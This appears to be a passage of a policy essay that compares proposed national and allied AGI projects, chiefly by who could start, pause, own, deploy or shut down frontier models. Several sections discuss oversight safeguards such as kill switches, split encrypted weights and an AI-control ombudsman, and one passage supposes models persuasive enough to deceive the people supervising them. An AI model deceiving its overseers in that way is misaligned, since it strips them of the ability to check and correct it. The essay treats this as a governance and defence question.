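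To get final authority over training and deployment, the government would also have to negotiate the right to approve each training run, a copy of the weights, permission to retrain the model, and limits on what the company did with its own copy. The company would have to promise not to continue a suspended run with private money. A lab with plenty of other customers might refuse these terms.

"Broad" contracting authority could leave even more to bargaining. The Pentagon can already sign "other transactions", agreements that fall outside most standard contracting rules, and it used one with Anthropic. This flexibility makes it easier to work with companies that dislike federal paperwork, but the government cannot fall back on standard terms if its negotiators leave something out.

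### Who ran the Manhattan Project

When Brigadier General Leslie Groves took command of the original Manhattan Project in September 1942, he almost immediately asked the head of the War Production Board for the right to use AAA, the top wartime priority rating. By Groves's account, the board's head refused until Groves threatened to tell the president that the project should be abandoned.

But Groves had much more than a rating. He ran the project for the Army, under a small policy committee and the secretary of war, who answered to the president. The government owned the main plants, and contractors operated them. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. DuPont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. It received its costs plus a fee of one dollar and gave up any patents. The University of California operated the Los Alamos laboratory,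 where scientists designed the bomb.

The contractors had considerable say over the engineering. DuPont's engineers added about 500 fuel channels to the first large Hanford reactor. Some physicists thought the extra channels unnecessary, but the reactor could not reach full power without them. The contractors had less say over the finished weapon. In July 1945, about 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the country had first rejected public surrender terms. The petition did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima.

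The commission's recommendation keeps the Manhattan Project's money, urgency and priority rating, but leaves out its commander, its government-owned plants, the government's ownership of the product and the chain of command that decided how to use it. We can therefore learn from the comparison how much effort the commissioners wanted, but very little about who they thought should be in charge.

The commissioners may have meant to leave such details to Congress, but the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is more specific. It calls for a government-owned, contractor-operated drone factory, roughly the arrangement at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It also calls for a new agency for sanctions and export controls. The commissioners left the agency's location to Congress but specified that it should report to a single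 cabinet official or to the president.

The Army's arrangements would be harder to copy with AI. DuPont had no commercial market for plutonium, so it lost little by handing over everything it made, whereas a frontier lab sells its customers much the same product that the government wants. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, object to the model because they think the Manhattan Project was too narrowly focused. They prefer the Apollo program, which they describe as a whole-of-society effort. That may be a better way to spread the benefits of AGI, but a broader coalition would not by itself determine who could stop a training run.

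### The evidence for a Chinese race

The recommendation is based on the premise that the US is in a race with China to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters when the report came out that China was "racing towards AGI". Critics soon pointed out that the report provided almost no evidence for this. AGI appears only a handful of times in its nearly 800 pages, always in the passages that recommend the American program.

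Helberg also argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This partly answers the critics, because it is a reason to want AGI first whether or not China is trying to build it, but it does not support the claim about China. Leland Miller, another commissioner, defended the commission's methods more generally. He told ChinaTalk that the commission's staff often push back when they think the evidence does not support a claim. Miller was discussing a later report, and the AGI recommendation looks like an exception.

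*Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, a January 2025 memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), offers some of the missing evidence. It identifies at least two Chinese national programs that openly aim to achieve AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. But the existence of these institutions doesn't show that the Chinese government has committed itself to a race.

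*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a later paper from the commission's own staff, complicates the picture. It explains that the term in Chinese documents translated as either "general AI" or "AGI" refers to broadly capable systems, without equating them with human intelligence. Chinese policy focuses on raising productivity and getting AI into factories, hospitals and public services. The paper leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or has adopted it because it lacks chips. In the second case, China might change course once it had more chips.

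On balance, the public evidence shows that China wants to lead in AI and that some Chinese institutions are working toward very general systems, but not that China has a counterpart to the program the commission proposed. The lack of evidence for such a program weakens the case for urgency, and some critics add that an American crash program could itself start the race.

### Parallel moonshots and an "Operation Warp Speed for AI"

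SCSP wanted several federal AGI programs at once. It reasoned that AGI does not depend on hardware alone, so the government could afford more than one attempt and would improve its chances by trying different approaches. A steering committee of technologists would report directly to the president for the first six months. SCSP took this idea from the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, which helped start work on radar and the atomic bomb.

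The memo's most concrete proposal is a large AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington. A general would lead the project, and the president's AI czar would oversee it. This comes closer to the Manhattan Project than anything in the commission's plan, because the government would control the site and presumably the machines. Officials could switch off a training run there. But SCSP mainly wanted the cluster for ready access to AGI applications, so it might only run models that private labs had trained elsewhere. Under the heading of nationalization, SCSP also asks the government to "clarify" the roles of government and the private sector, which leaves the main question of control open.

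Parallel programs would make a pause harder to arrange. If the general stopped a run on the military cluster because of ambiguous safety results, the other programs could continue unless someone had authority over all of them. The steering committee might have that authority for six months, though SCSP does not say so.

Putting a general in charge would follow the example of Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program that sped up COVID-19 vaccine development. A general ran its operations but shared the leadership with a former pharmaceutical executive. The economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye proposed a looser version in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). Laye's target is AIR-10, the system from the IAPS forecast that would speed up AI research tenfold. The government would define the goal, write the tests, pay for some research in public laboratories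 and startups, and coordinate compute. It would also protect the work from spies and manage public disclosures.

Laye is certain that this would produce AIR-10 within a year, but offers little support for the prediction. Laye also takes the IAPS workshop as confirmation that a new Manhattan Project is not feasible, which overstates the workshop's findings. The participants thought a government-led project was unlikely but quite possible.

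Vaccines are an awkward model for controlling AI. The government funded trials and factories and bought doses in advance, while the companies kept their products. A separate agency, the Food and Drug Administration, decided whether the public could use them. No federal agency has comparable legal power over AI models, and Laye does not propose one. Writing the tests would let officials decide whether a company had reached AIR-10. The power to manage disclosures might let them delay an announcement, but a lab could still use its model internally.

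### What became of the recommendation

The commission left the AGI program out of the technology recommendations it published in 2025 and instead asked for a "Quantum First" national goal with a 2030 deadline. It was more careful in its claims about China this time, writing that it presumed, for the purposes of the recommendation, that China was racing to build code-breaking quantum computers. One item on advanced technology competition is classified and may include some version of the AGI program.

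The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on November 18 and devotes a chapter to China's efforts to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes the report's 30 recommendations and mentions no AGI program. The report's main AI proposals are defensive. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, would need independent security assessments and time-limited approval for certain sensitive uses. Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales did not displace American demand for chip manufacturing and AI capacity. Like a DX rating, this requirement affects who gets served first.

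The commissioners may have decided that export controls were working. According to *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026), the new report describes a substantial gap in compute between the two countries and attributes it largely to the controls. A change of leadership is a less likely explanation, because the current chair and vice chair, Randall Schriver and Kuiken, were already vice chair and a commissioner when they discussed the 2024 report with Axios (2025).

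Congress has not created the program. In the defense authorization act for 2026, it told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI, but that falls far short of a Manhattan Project. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) described Congress as unprepared and far from agreement with the president on what the government's role should be, and proposed another commission as the remedy.

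### The two test cases

If Congress revived the 2024 plan, the answers to the five questions would depend on the contracts. The table compares the Manhattan Project with the plan under standard contract terms, assuming the lab adds its own money and uses its own computers.

| | Manhattan Project | Commission's plan, standard terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts? | Army, with the president's approval | Company |
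| Who stops? | Army or president | Company; government only for the work it funds |
| Who holds the product? | Army | Company, and the government if the contract requires delivery |
| Who decides use? | President | Company; a license covers government use |
| Who can dismiss the leadership? | President or secretary of war | Company's board |

In the delay case, officials want to postpone the next training run and the lab wants to go ahead. If the contract includes a stop-work clause, the contracting officer can suspend the work for 90 days, almost exactly the three months in question. But the lab could continue on its own chips with its own money. Withdrawing the lab's DX rating would slow its next data center but wouldn't affect the chips it had already installed.

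Officials would have even less control if they wanted to hurry and the lab wanted the delay. They could threaten to end the contract and give the money to a competitor, but they could not begin the run themselves without the weights, the staff and the compute. The competitor might take months to catch up, which would defeat the purpose of hurrying. Officials would also have a reason not to order a pause themselves, because Congress would have told them to race and they would have to explain how a pause helped.

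In the deployment case, how the government could use the model would depend on its license. If the government bought ordinary commercial access, the company could enforce restrictions like the ones Anthropic placed on Claude. If it paid for the whole model and received the weights, it would have a much better claim to use them as it wished, although it might still need the company's help to remove restrictions built in during training.

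The government would find it harder to prevent a release it opposed. Paying for a model does not give the government a general veto over what the company does with its own copy, so officials would have to negotiate one in advance or rely on other laws, such as export controls. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that the president alone can order the launch of American nuclear weapons, while the heads of frontier companies make the consequential decisions about releasing AI models. Under the commission's plan, those executives would keep making these decisions, and their companies would receive more federal money and faster deliveries.

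## Merging the leading labs into a government-led consortium

Federal contracts would leave the frontier labs as separate, competing companies. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the government to go further and merge the leading labs into one national effort, so the United States would no longer have several AGI programs to coordinate.

### Aschenbrenner's merged project

In Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, the labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), much as AI companies made safety commitments to the White House in 2023 that no law required. The labs, the big cloud companies and the government would form a joint venture, perhaps through defense contracts. Researchers might not become federal employees, but the venture would be "functionally a project of the national security state".

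Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would face extreme vetting and constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies would go back to developing civilian products, and the government would keep the military uses.

Aschenbrenner forecasts the merger, the joint venture and the secure site for 2027 or 2028, but he makes fewer recommendations. He wants the government to start a couple of years before AI takes over AI research, to leave time to improve security and build "a functioning merged lab". He suggests Senate confirmation for key officials, because Congress and Vice President Truman knew little or nothing about the Manhattan Project. He also wants democracies to build superintelligence together and share its peaceful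 benefits with countries that give up their own projects.

He leaves open most of what would determine who controls the venture:

- Who heads it, and who can dismiss that person?
- Do the companies, the venture or the government own the weights?
- How do the partners settle a dispute, and can a lab leave?

Such details, he writes, are "a story for another day".

By December 2026 the labs had not begun to merge. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes them as creating a national structure to govern themselves. But lab executives have at least discussed a merger. In October, Altman told OpenAI's employees about three proposals that the industry had considered, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. A Chinese summary, 龙玥's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, reports that he called one the "Demis plan", after the DeepMind co-founder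 Demis Hassabis, who suggested about ten years ago that labs pool their work in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. The plan would merge the main companies, or at least combine their output, and supply new models to cooperating countries.

Altman preferred an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and told staff that OpenAI must not give ground to its competitors. In his remaining scenario, also described in The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), a single company shuts out everyone else. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". That position is hard to reconcile with a merger, at least a voluntary one.

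### Is a lab like Boeing or Lockheed Martin?

In the kind of defense contracting that Aschenbrenner has in mind, the Pentagon tells Boeing or Lockheed Martin what it needs, the company builds it, and the military decides when to use it. Boeing could not bomb anyone with its own aircraft, because it has no munitions, combat pilots or legal authority.

A lab can use a model in its own data center as soon as training finishes. Unlike Boeing, which gives up a bomber when it delivers it, the lab still has the model after giving the government a copy. To give the government the same practical control over the model that the military has over its aircraft, the venture would have to train the model on machines the government controls, or move the weights to those machines and delete every other copy.

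The labs train general models for paying customers and then adapt them, rather than building to a government specification. They can also choose how much of a military project to take on. In a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, OpenAI limited its part to voice control, while xAI worked on the whole project, according to The Decoder. Aircraft makers can also decline to bid, but they rarely restrict how the Pentagon may use a product it has bought, as Anthropic did with Claude.

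Aschenbrenner has a better argument in his comparison with Boeing, which built the B-29, B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military, then used the technology for a passenger jet, the 707. He expects AI companies to turn to civilian products in the same way once the world is stable. But civilian products came first in AI, and the labs already depend on the income. A merged project could reserve the newest model for the government and let the companies sell older ones. Customers would pay less for older models, so Congress would have to replace the lost income, and businesses abroad might switch to Chinese models.

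Even a specification does not give the government everything it needs. The Pentagon can decide where its F-35 fighters fly, but it failed to buy all the technical data for them and still relies on Lockheed for much of the maintenance. A government that owned a model's weights might likewise have full authority over the model's use but depend on the lab's researchers to retrain it or find out why it had started to misbehave.

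### Antitrust law

Lockheed Martin came out of a wave of mergers that the government encouraged. In 1993, defense officials told industry executives over dinner that shrinking budgets could not support them all. By the Pentagon's later count, the number of major aerospace and defense contractors fell from 51 in the 1990s to 5. A dominant customer can apparently prompt many mergers without ordering them. But when Lockheed Martin tried to buy Northrop Grumman, the Justice Department sued in 1998, with the Pentagon's support, and Lockheed gave up.

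The Clayton Act prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and a merger of the leading AI labs almost certainly would. A president could tell the Justice Department not to sue, but state attorneys general and private parties could still do so.

Private plaintiffs have already sued over cooperation much milder than a merger. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging labs to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed agreement the same day. Six days later, four paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They argue that a joint slowdown would give subscribers less for their money, but they do not object to a company slowing down on its own. According to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a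 Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on the executives' public statements. Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, consider the request a ruse. Lawyers disagree about whether existing law permits genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation without an exemption, as the debate in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows. A merger is not narrowly tailored, so the labs would need a new law or an existing exemption either way.

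The Defense Production Act allows the government to organize "voluntary agreements" among competitors for national defense. The government must start the process, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. Federal officials monitor the meetings. Companies that follow the agreement have a defense against antitrust suits, including suits under state law. An agreement lasts up to five years, and the government can renew it.

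Past agreements covered matters such as emergency shipping and, in 2020, medical supplies for the pandemic. They coordinated separate companies without combining their ownership, so a court might not accept one as legal protection for a permanent merger. Such agreements seem better suited to a looser consortium, in which the labs share research, pool chips and agree on when to pause but keep their own shareholders. That could remove much of the race between the labs, though each would keep its own model weights and could still leave.

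Congress could also pass a law for the project. It would have to appropriate the money anyway, and the same act could exempt the merger from antitrust law, name the head of the venture and decide who owns the model weights.

### Dividing the shares

The partners would also have to agree on what each was worth. Suppose two labs, a cloud company and the government agree to form a joint venture and divide ownership by the value of their contributions. Just before they sign, one lab's unreleased model turns out to be better than anyone knew, and that lab now says it is worth $1 trillion.

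| Partner | Original value | Original share | Share after Lab B's revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | $800 billion | 40% | 33% |
| Lab B | $600 billion | 30% | 42% |
| Cloud company | $300 billion | 15% | 12.5% |
| Government | $300 billion | 15% | 12.5% |

One set of test results has changed which company is the largest partner. Lab B would need to reveal some of its best work to prove this, but antitrust law limits what competitors can tell each other before a merger closes. The labs could hire outside experts to review the secrets, as merging companies often do, though this would be slow for a venture that is supposed to win a race.

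The government holds only a small minority stake in both columns, although it has put in $300 billion. To control the consortium, it would need rights that do not depend on its equity, such as a special share with a veto or a contract that puts its own official in charge. Separating control from profit would probably also make the valuation easier, because the companies would argue only about money.

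Boards and investors would have to consent, and the labs have quite different owners:

- Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, so its board could probably contribute the lab without asking shareholders to vote. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the British government could review the transfer on national security grounds.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI's company. Microsoft is a major shareholder with rights to OpenAI's technology. For years, Microsoft's commercial rights would have lapsed if OpenAI achieved AGI, but that clause appeared to end in April 2026, according to Willison (2026). The venture could therefore no longer count on AGI to clear Microsoft's claim.
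- Google and Amazon both own stakes in Anthropic, so the cloud companies could be on two sides of the negotiation.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public. A market price would make them easier to value, but they would have many more owners to satisfy. Both are public benefit corporations, so their directors may weigh a public mission against shareholders' returns. This gives directors some legal room to accept a lower price for the sake of safety, though how much is unclear, and investors would probably sue. Foreign investors also complicate a merger, because the Pentagon restricts foreign influence over companies that do classified work. Gladstone AI's plan for a project that stays private includes its own way of paying investors.

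The merger could fail if even one lab refused to join and raced ahead on its own. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government power over how resources are allocated, against such a lab, but whether this would work is disputed.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised something close to a merger. If another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The two sides would work out the specifics case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

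The promise still seems to stand, at least on paper. OpenAI kept the charter, including this promise, when it restructured in 2025, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new set of principles published in April 2026, does not repeat the promise. It says only that OpenAI expects to need to collaborate at times with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. It does not say that the new principles replace the charter.

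The clause would be of limited use to a government that wanted a merger. OpenAI would judge for itself whether the other project shared its values and was close enough to success. A federal project might qualify, since the clause refers to any "project", not only to companies. Even then, OpenAI could assist it by lending researchers or compute while keeping its own weights and executives. The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee the restructured company and might press it to honor the charter, but its directors would decide first. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Those nine would have to weigh the nonprofit's mission against the investors' interest in continuing to compete.

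### An allied partnership under American command

Aschenbrenner models his proposed alliance on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb and not to use it against others without each other's consent. Britain formally consented to its use against Japan in July 1945. Congress ended most nuclear sharing the next year, and Britain gave up its veto in 1948. An ally that joined an AGI project on similar terms might reasonably doubt that its veto would last after the project succeeded.

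Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership that would give allies less formal power. American allies and companies would help pay for one frontier project, and the US government would make the decisions. Allies and companies would be entitled to notice and consultation but not votes. Belfield considers giving each country a veto, giving each country one vote, and weighting votes by money, as the International Monetary Fund does. All three could produce gridlock or let other countries outvote the United States, which Belfield thinks Washington would not accept.

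The allies' influence would come mainly from their ability to leave. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and Japan and South Korea provide other parts of the supply chain. They could withdraw those resources or even start a project without the United States, though Belfield calls that very much a second-best option for them. The partnership would therefore have to act in ways that most members could more or less accept. The closest model is the F-35 program, which had one lead contractor, subcontractors in several countries and three tiers of foreign partners. The partners' access depended on their contributions, and the United States came first.

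Belfield's partnership could start without a merger. It would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one pilot model, and expand if that went well. Later, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, or for a time exclusively. Private labs could join it, train smaller models, or build on the partnership's models. This avoids both the valuation problem and the cost of buying the labs, which Belfield puts in the trillions. However, a lab that could not buy chips would have little choice about whether to join.

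The partnership could give users in member countries access to the finished model over the internet, or it could send the weights to licensed companies and agencies, which would adapt the model subject to inspection. Belfield compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium for power stations. But a licensee could copy the weights, whereas a power station uses up its fuel.

Belfield ranks the partnership above both a private and a purely national project on criteria including legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but last on feasibility. One argument for the partnership is that the United States would find it harder to start a training run secretly if allies had to know the timing, compute and data in advance. Belfield ranks it below a national project on security. The national security agencies would guard the clusters, which would be in the United States. Researchers might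 need citizenship, and would work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. Companies cannot lawfully exclude foreign nationals from jobs unless the government requires it, so they could not impose a citizenship requirement on their own.

### Intelsat for AGI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, proposes a project in which US allies would have a vote. Its structure is borrowed from Intelsat, the international satellite organization that began in 1964 with an American majority. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project unless it approved them. The project would hire one or more labs to build AGI, own the resulting models, and pay for training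 runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the labs would otherwise attempt.

Voting power would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other founders would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, including those that did not join but agreed not to train frontier models. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. Companies could own shares but not vote.

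Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). Major decisions include which lab to hire, when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights, and what limits to set on the values the lab trains into it.

The 52 percent figure holds only if every share carries a vote. If companies bought the last 23 percent, or if it were still unsold, those shares would carry no votes and the American percentage of the votes would rise. Forethought also leaves it unclear whether countries in good standing could vote without joining.

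| Who holds the last 23 percent | US votes if countries in good standing vote | US votes if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 52% | 58% |
| Companies only, or nobody yet | 68% | 78% |

In the bottom row, the United States passes the two-thirds threshold by itself, so only the rule about six founders would restrain it. Forethought's draft treaty omits that rule and requires only two thirds of the votes. This is probably an oversight in what Forethought describes as work in progress, and it would be easy to fix. As drafted, though, the treaty could let the United States make even the major decisions alone in the project's first years.

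Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Half of the data centers would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, which nobody could decrypt unless six founders agreed. The encryption would protect stored copies better than copies in use, because a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it. A host government could also send soldiers into a data center to disconnect the kill switch.

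Neither allied design would give companies a formal share of final authority. Belfield's partnership would give all of it to the United States. In Forethought's project, the United States could block anything and decide most things alone, but it would need allies to deploy a model, provided someone fixed the voting rule.

### The two test cases

Some entries in the table are inferences.

| | Aschenbrenner's merger | Allied partnership | Intelsat for AGI |
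|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts? | Unspecified | US government, after consultation | United States, by simple majority |
| Who stops? | Unspecified | US government | United States; perhaps any founder, by kill switch |
| Who holds the weights? | Unspecified | The partnership, and perhaps its licensees | The project; founders hold encrypted parts |
| Who decides use? | Government for military uses; companies for later civilian uses | US government; licensees within their licenses | Two thirds of votes and of founders |
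| Who can dismiss the leadership? | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |

In the delay case, a merger would reduce the competitive risk of waiting. Aschenbrenner notes that the United States may want to "spend some of our lead" on safety. Separate labs could do this only by agreement. If every leading American lab had joined, none could overtake the project during the three months, though a Chinese lab with the stolen weights still might. The safety researchers and the intelligence officers would also work for the same project, presumably with the same clearances, and could compare their evidence directly.

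Aschenbrenner's design does not specify who would then make the decision. He plainly wants the venture to work like a military command, in which a Senate-confirmed director would decide and the president could overrule the director. But joint ventures usually work like companies, in which case the board would decide and the labs might outvote the government.

Merging the labs would give researchers less power to resist a decision they thought reckless. OpenAI's board reinstated Sam Altman as CEO in 2023 after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. In a merged project, security rules could make it hard to leave, and there might be no other American frontier lab to join.

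Under Belfield's partnership, the US government would decide whether to delay a training run after hearing from its allies. The allies could threaten to withhold chips, but this would mostly affect the next cluster, not a run due to start that month. Forethought does not list starting a training run among its major decisions, so under its design the United States could order or refuse the delay with its own votes, unless the project's safety policy, which needs a two-thirds vote, required a pause. An ally that wanted to wait might also use its kill switch. If a single founder could do so alone, any of nine governments could stop a run that only the United States could start.

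In the deployment case, the Pentagon could not switch suppliers as it did in 2026, because the merged venture would have no American rival. A vague agreement might help persuade the labs to sign, but it would let whoever controlled the computers settle the most serious disputes.

The partners could also disagree about a public release. Aschenbrenner would let companies pursue civilian uses once the danger had passed, but he does not say who would decide that it had. The companies and the government would probably disagree about the date, because the companies would lose money during the emergency while the government had sole use of the best models. Under Forethought's rules, the United States could block a release but would need the support of five other founders to approve one. The lab that built the model would not own it or have a vote, though the project would still need that lab's researchers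 to train the next model.

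## A privately run project under federal supervision

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, think private companies should run a merged venture's laboratory from day to day. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (April 2025), they propose that companies do the research while the government supervises them and watches for a few specific dangers. They say much less about who would prevail if a company and its supervisors disagreed.

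### The evidence for the plan

The Harrises spent 12 months on the report and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, lab researchers and executives, and constitutional lawyers. They also asked officials from dozens of departments and agencies which part of the government should own a national project. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes Gladstone as a four-person firm that writes reports on AI safety and briefs officials. An earlier Gladstone report, which the State Department commissioned, drew on more than 200 interviews.

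Most of the interviewees are anonymous, so readers cannot check what they said or find out how the Harrises chose them. The Harrises had spent four years working with a network of insiders at labs and security agencies, which may lean toward people who already thought superintelligence was close. They also rarely give numbers. Their range for the risk of losing control of a superintelligence, informed by 12 current or former lab researchers, is wide, with typical estimates from 10 to 80 percent. Their design depends heavily on the claim that the government would run the project badly, but the only support they report is that most of the energy, defense and security specialists they talked to agreed.

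Gladstone also redacted parts of the report, mostly passages that seem to concern ways to attack data centers or disrupt Chinese projects. The pages on the chain of command have no redactions, so secrecy does not explain the gaps there.

### Who would do what

The Harrises conclude that if a single department oversees the project, it will probably have to be the Department of Energy, supported by agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency. The department has experience with supercomputers, though not much with the kind that train modern AI. It also knows about infrastructure, security, nonproliferation and power supply. Participants in the IAPS forecast were less sure that a civilian department would be in charge.

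*America's Superintelligence Project* divides the work roughly as follows:

- Companies run the project day to day.
- The government supervises at a high level and closely monitors security, control of the AI systems, and the integrity of the chain of command.
- Private investors pay for much of the work that makes models more capable, and share the profits from models that the project can sell securely.
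- Taxpayers pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI.

The Harrises discuss which part of the government should own the project, but they do not specify who would own the model weights.

Their interviewees, including some inside the government, doubted that officials could run such a project well. Frontier AI changes quickly and unpredictably, and a lab has to commit talent and money fast, on strong convictions. This is a good reason to let a company choose its own experiments and buy its own chips, but a weaker reason to let it decide whether to start a major training run. A decision that could delay a project by three months can probably wait a day for an official's signature. The government's lack of expertise would also make the project harder to monitor, since officials who couldn't run a frontier lab might have trouble recognizing when one had become unsafe.

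The other reason for private operation is money. The Harrises note that the big cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20 percent of federal discretionary spending, and they expect a national project to cost significantly more than that each year. Congress might appropriate that much after a frightening demonstration of AI's capabilities, but they think it would then be too late to start a project with reasonable security. So they would keep private investors interested with profits and perhaps tax breaks. If the labs merged, the project could divide revenue among them in proportion to their market values at the time.

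Under this arrangement, investors would earn nothing from a model until someone judged it safe to sell. If, for example, a finished model would earn them $48 billion a year, each extra month of testing would cost them $4 billion, and they would presumably press the testers to finish sooner. The Harrises do not say who would do the testing.

They also want Congress to provide "no-year" funding, which an agency can carry over across years, so that budget fights cannot halt the project. They acknowledge that Congress would give up some power. Annual budgets are one of the few ways Congress can stop a program that the president supports, so no-year funding could considerably weaken oversight.

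### Borrowing from the nuclear chain of command

*America's Superintelligence Project* warns that whoever controls a superintelligence could use it for personal or ideological ends. It says a political appointee on a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history, and the Harrises are just as worried about lab executives. They looked to the nuclear chain of command for ideas because it also has to balance security, speed and democratic accountability.

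The Harrises argue that base commanders or similar officers have authority to launch nuclear weapons in some contexts, so the chain of command does not always begin with the president. President Eisenhower did give some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, but under today's publicly known rules only the president can order a launch, so the example may describe the Cold War better than the present. In an AI project, the Harrises would let cyber operators or security officials make some narrow decisions in real time and send the rest to someone with more democratic accountability. For example, an operator might be allowed to shut out an intruder at once but need the president's approval to attack a foreign data center. The Harrises leave the project's designers to work out which decisions belong in each group.

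The Harrises would probably require several leaders, each responsible for a different concern such as strategy, security or control, to approve training runs that might produce major weapons capabilities. A former senior intelligence executive suggested adding an ombudsman for AI control. The Harrises would give the ombudsman some authority over development and deployment across the whole project, and have them report directly to the project's leadership.

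The Harrises ask how many people should have to approve a major decision and which decisions are major, but they don't answer either question. Suppose the heads of strategy and security want to start a training run and the head of control objects. If all three must approve, the head of control can block the run alone, but if two approvals are enough, the run goes ahead. Neither rule would stop a run that had already begun, unless the leaders had to renew their approval during the run.

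A model is also harder to guard than a weapon. A nuclear missile's crew essentially chooses only where to aim and whether to launch, so its designers know exactly which act to protect with codes and keys. A model accepts any instruction a user can type. Someone who wanted to attack a power grid could ask for the attack outright, or request a series of innocent-looking programs and combine them later. A guard would need to understand each request and perhaps how it fitted with the previous thousand. The Harrises want some way to validate prompts to the most dangerous models, but they do not propose one.

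Requiring a second person to be present whenever someone uses the model might help, though less than the same rule does in a missile silo, because the model could be very persuasive. The Harrises suggest that testers use the project's own models to try to convince colleagues of something false but strategically important. Once the models became good enough at this, nobody would be allowed to query them unsupervised. This rule would work less well if a model could fool both people.

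### Direct access to researchers

Dozens of people in labs and in government complained to the Harrises that the labs filter what officials hear. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, some labs use their policy teams as a "smokescreen", while researchers who want to share their concerns are not allowed to. The Harrises therefore want the project's overseers to talk to technical researchers "directly and constantly", including those who work on capabilities. They would also protect whistleblowers and require staff to report problems.

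This channel is probably the most useful part of the plan, because if a company employs nearly all the experts, its supervisors can only oversee it as well as their information allows. The Harrises would want the same channel even without a national project.

The Harrises saw no noticeable difference in how researchers with and without a financial stake in a lab viewed the risk of losing control of AI. This is some evidence that such a stake doesn't lead researchers to play down a lab's risks, but it comes from only 12 people. Disagreement among researchers is a bigger difficulty. Overseers with direct access to them would hear the whole argument and would need enough expertise to judge it.

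The Harrises also raise questions for the project's designers about how to remove leaders who seem compromised without giving spies a way to remove honest ones, how leaders would answer to elected representatives, and how the project's technology would eventually reach the market. They point out that nobody has experience designing oversight for something like this. Their plan leaves these questions open, so it doesn't establish who could dismiss the people in charge.

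### Contractor-operated federal laboratories

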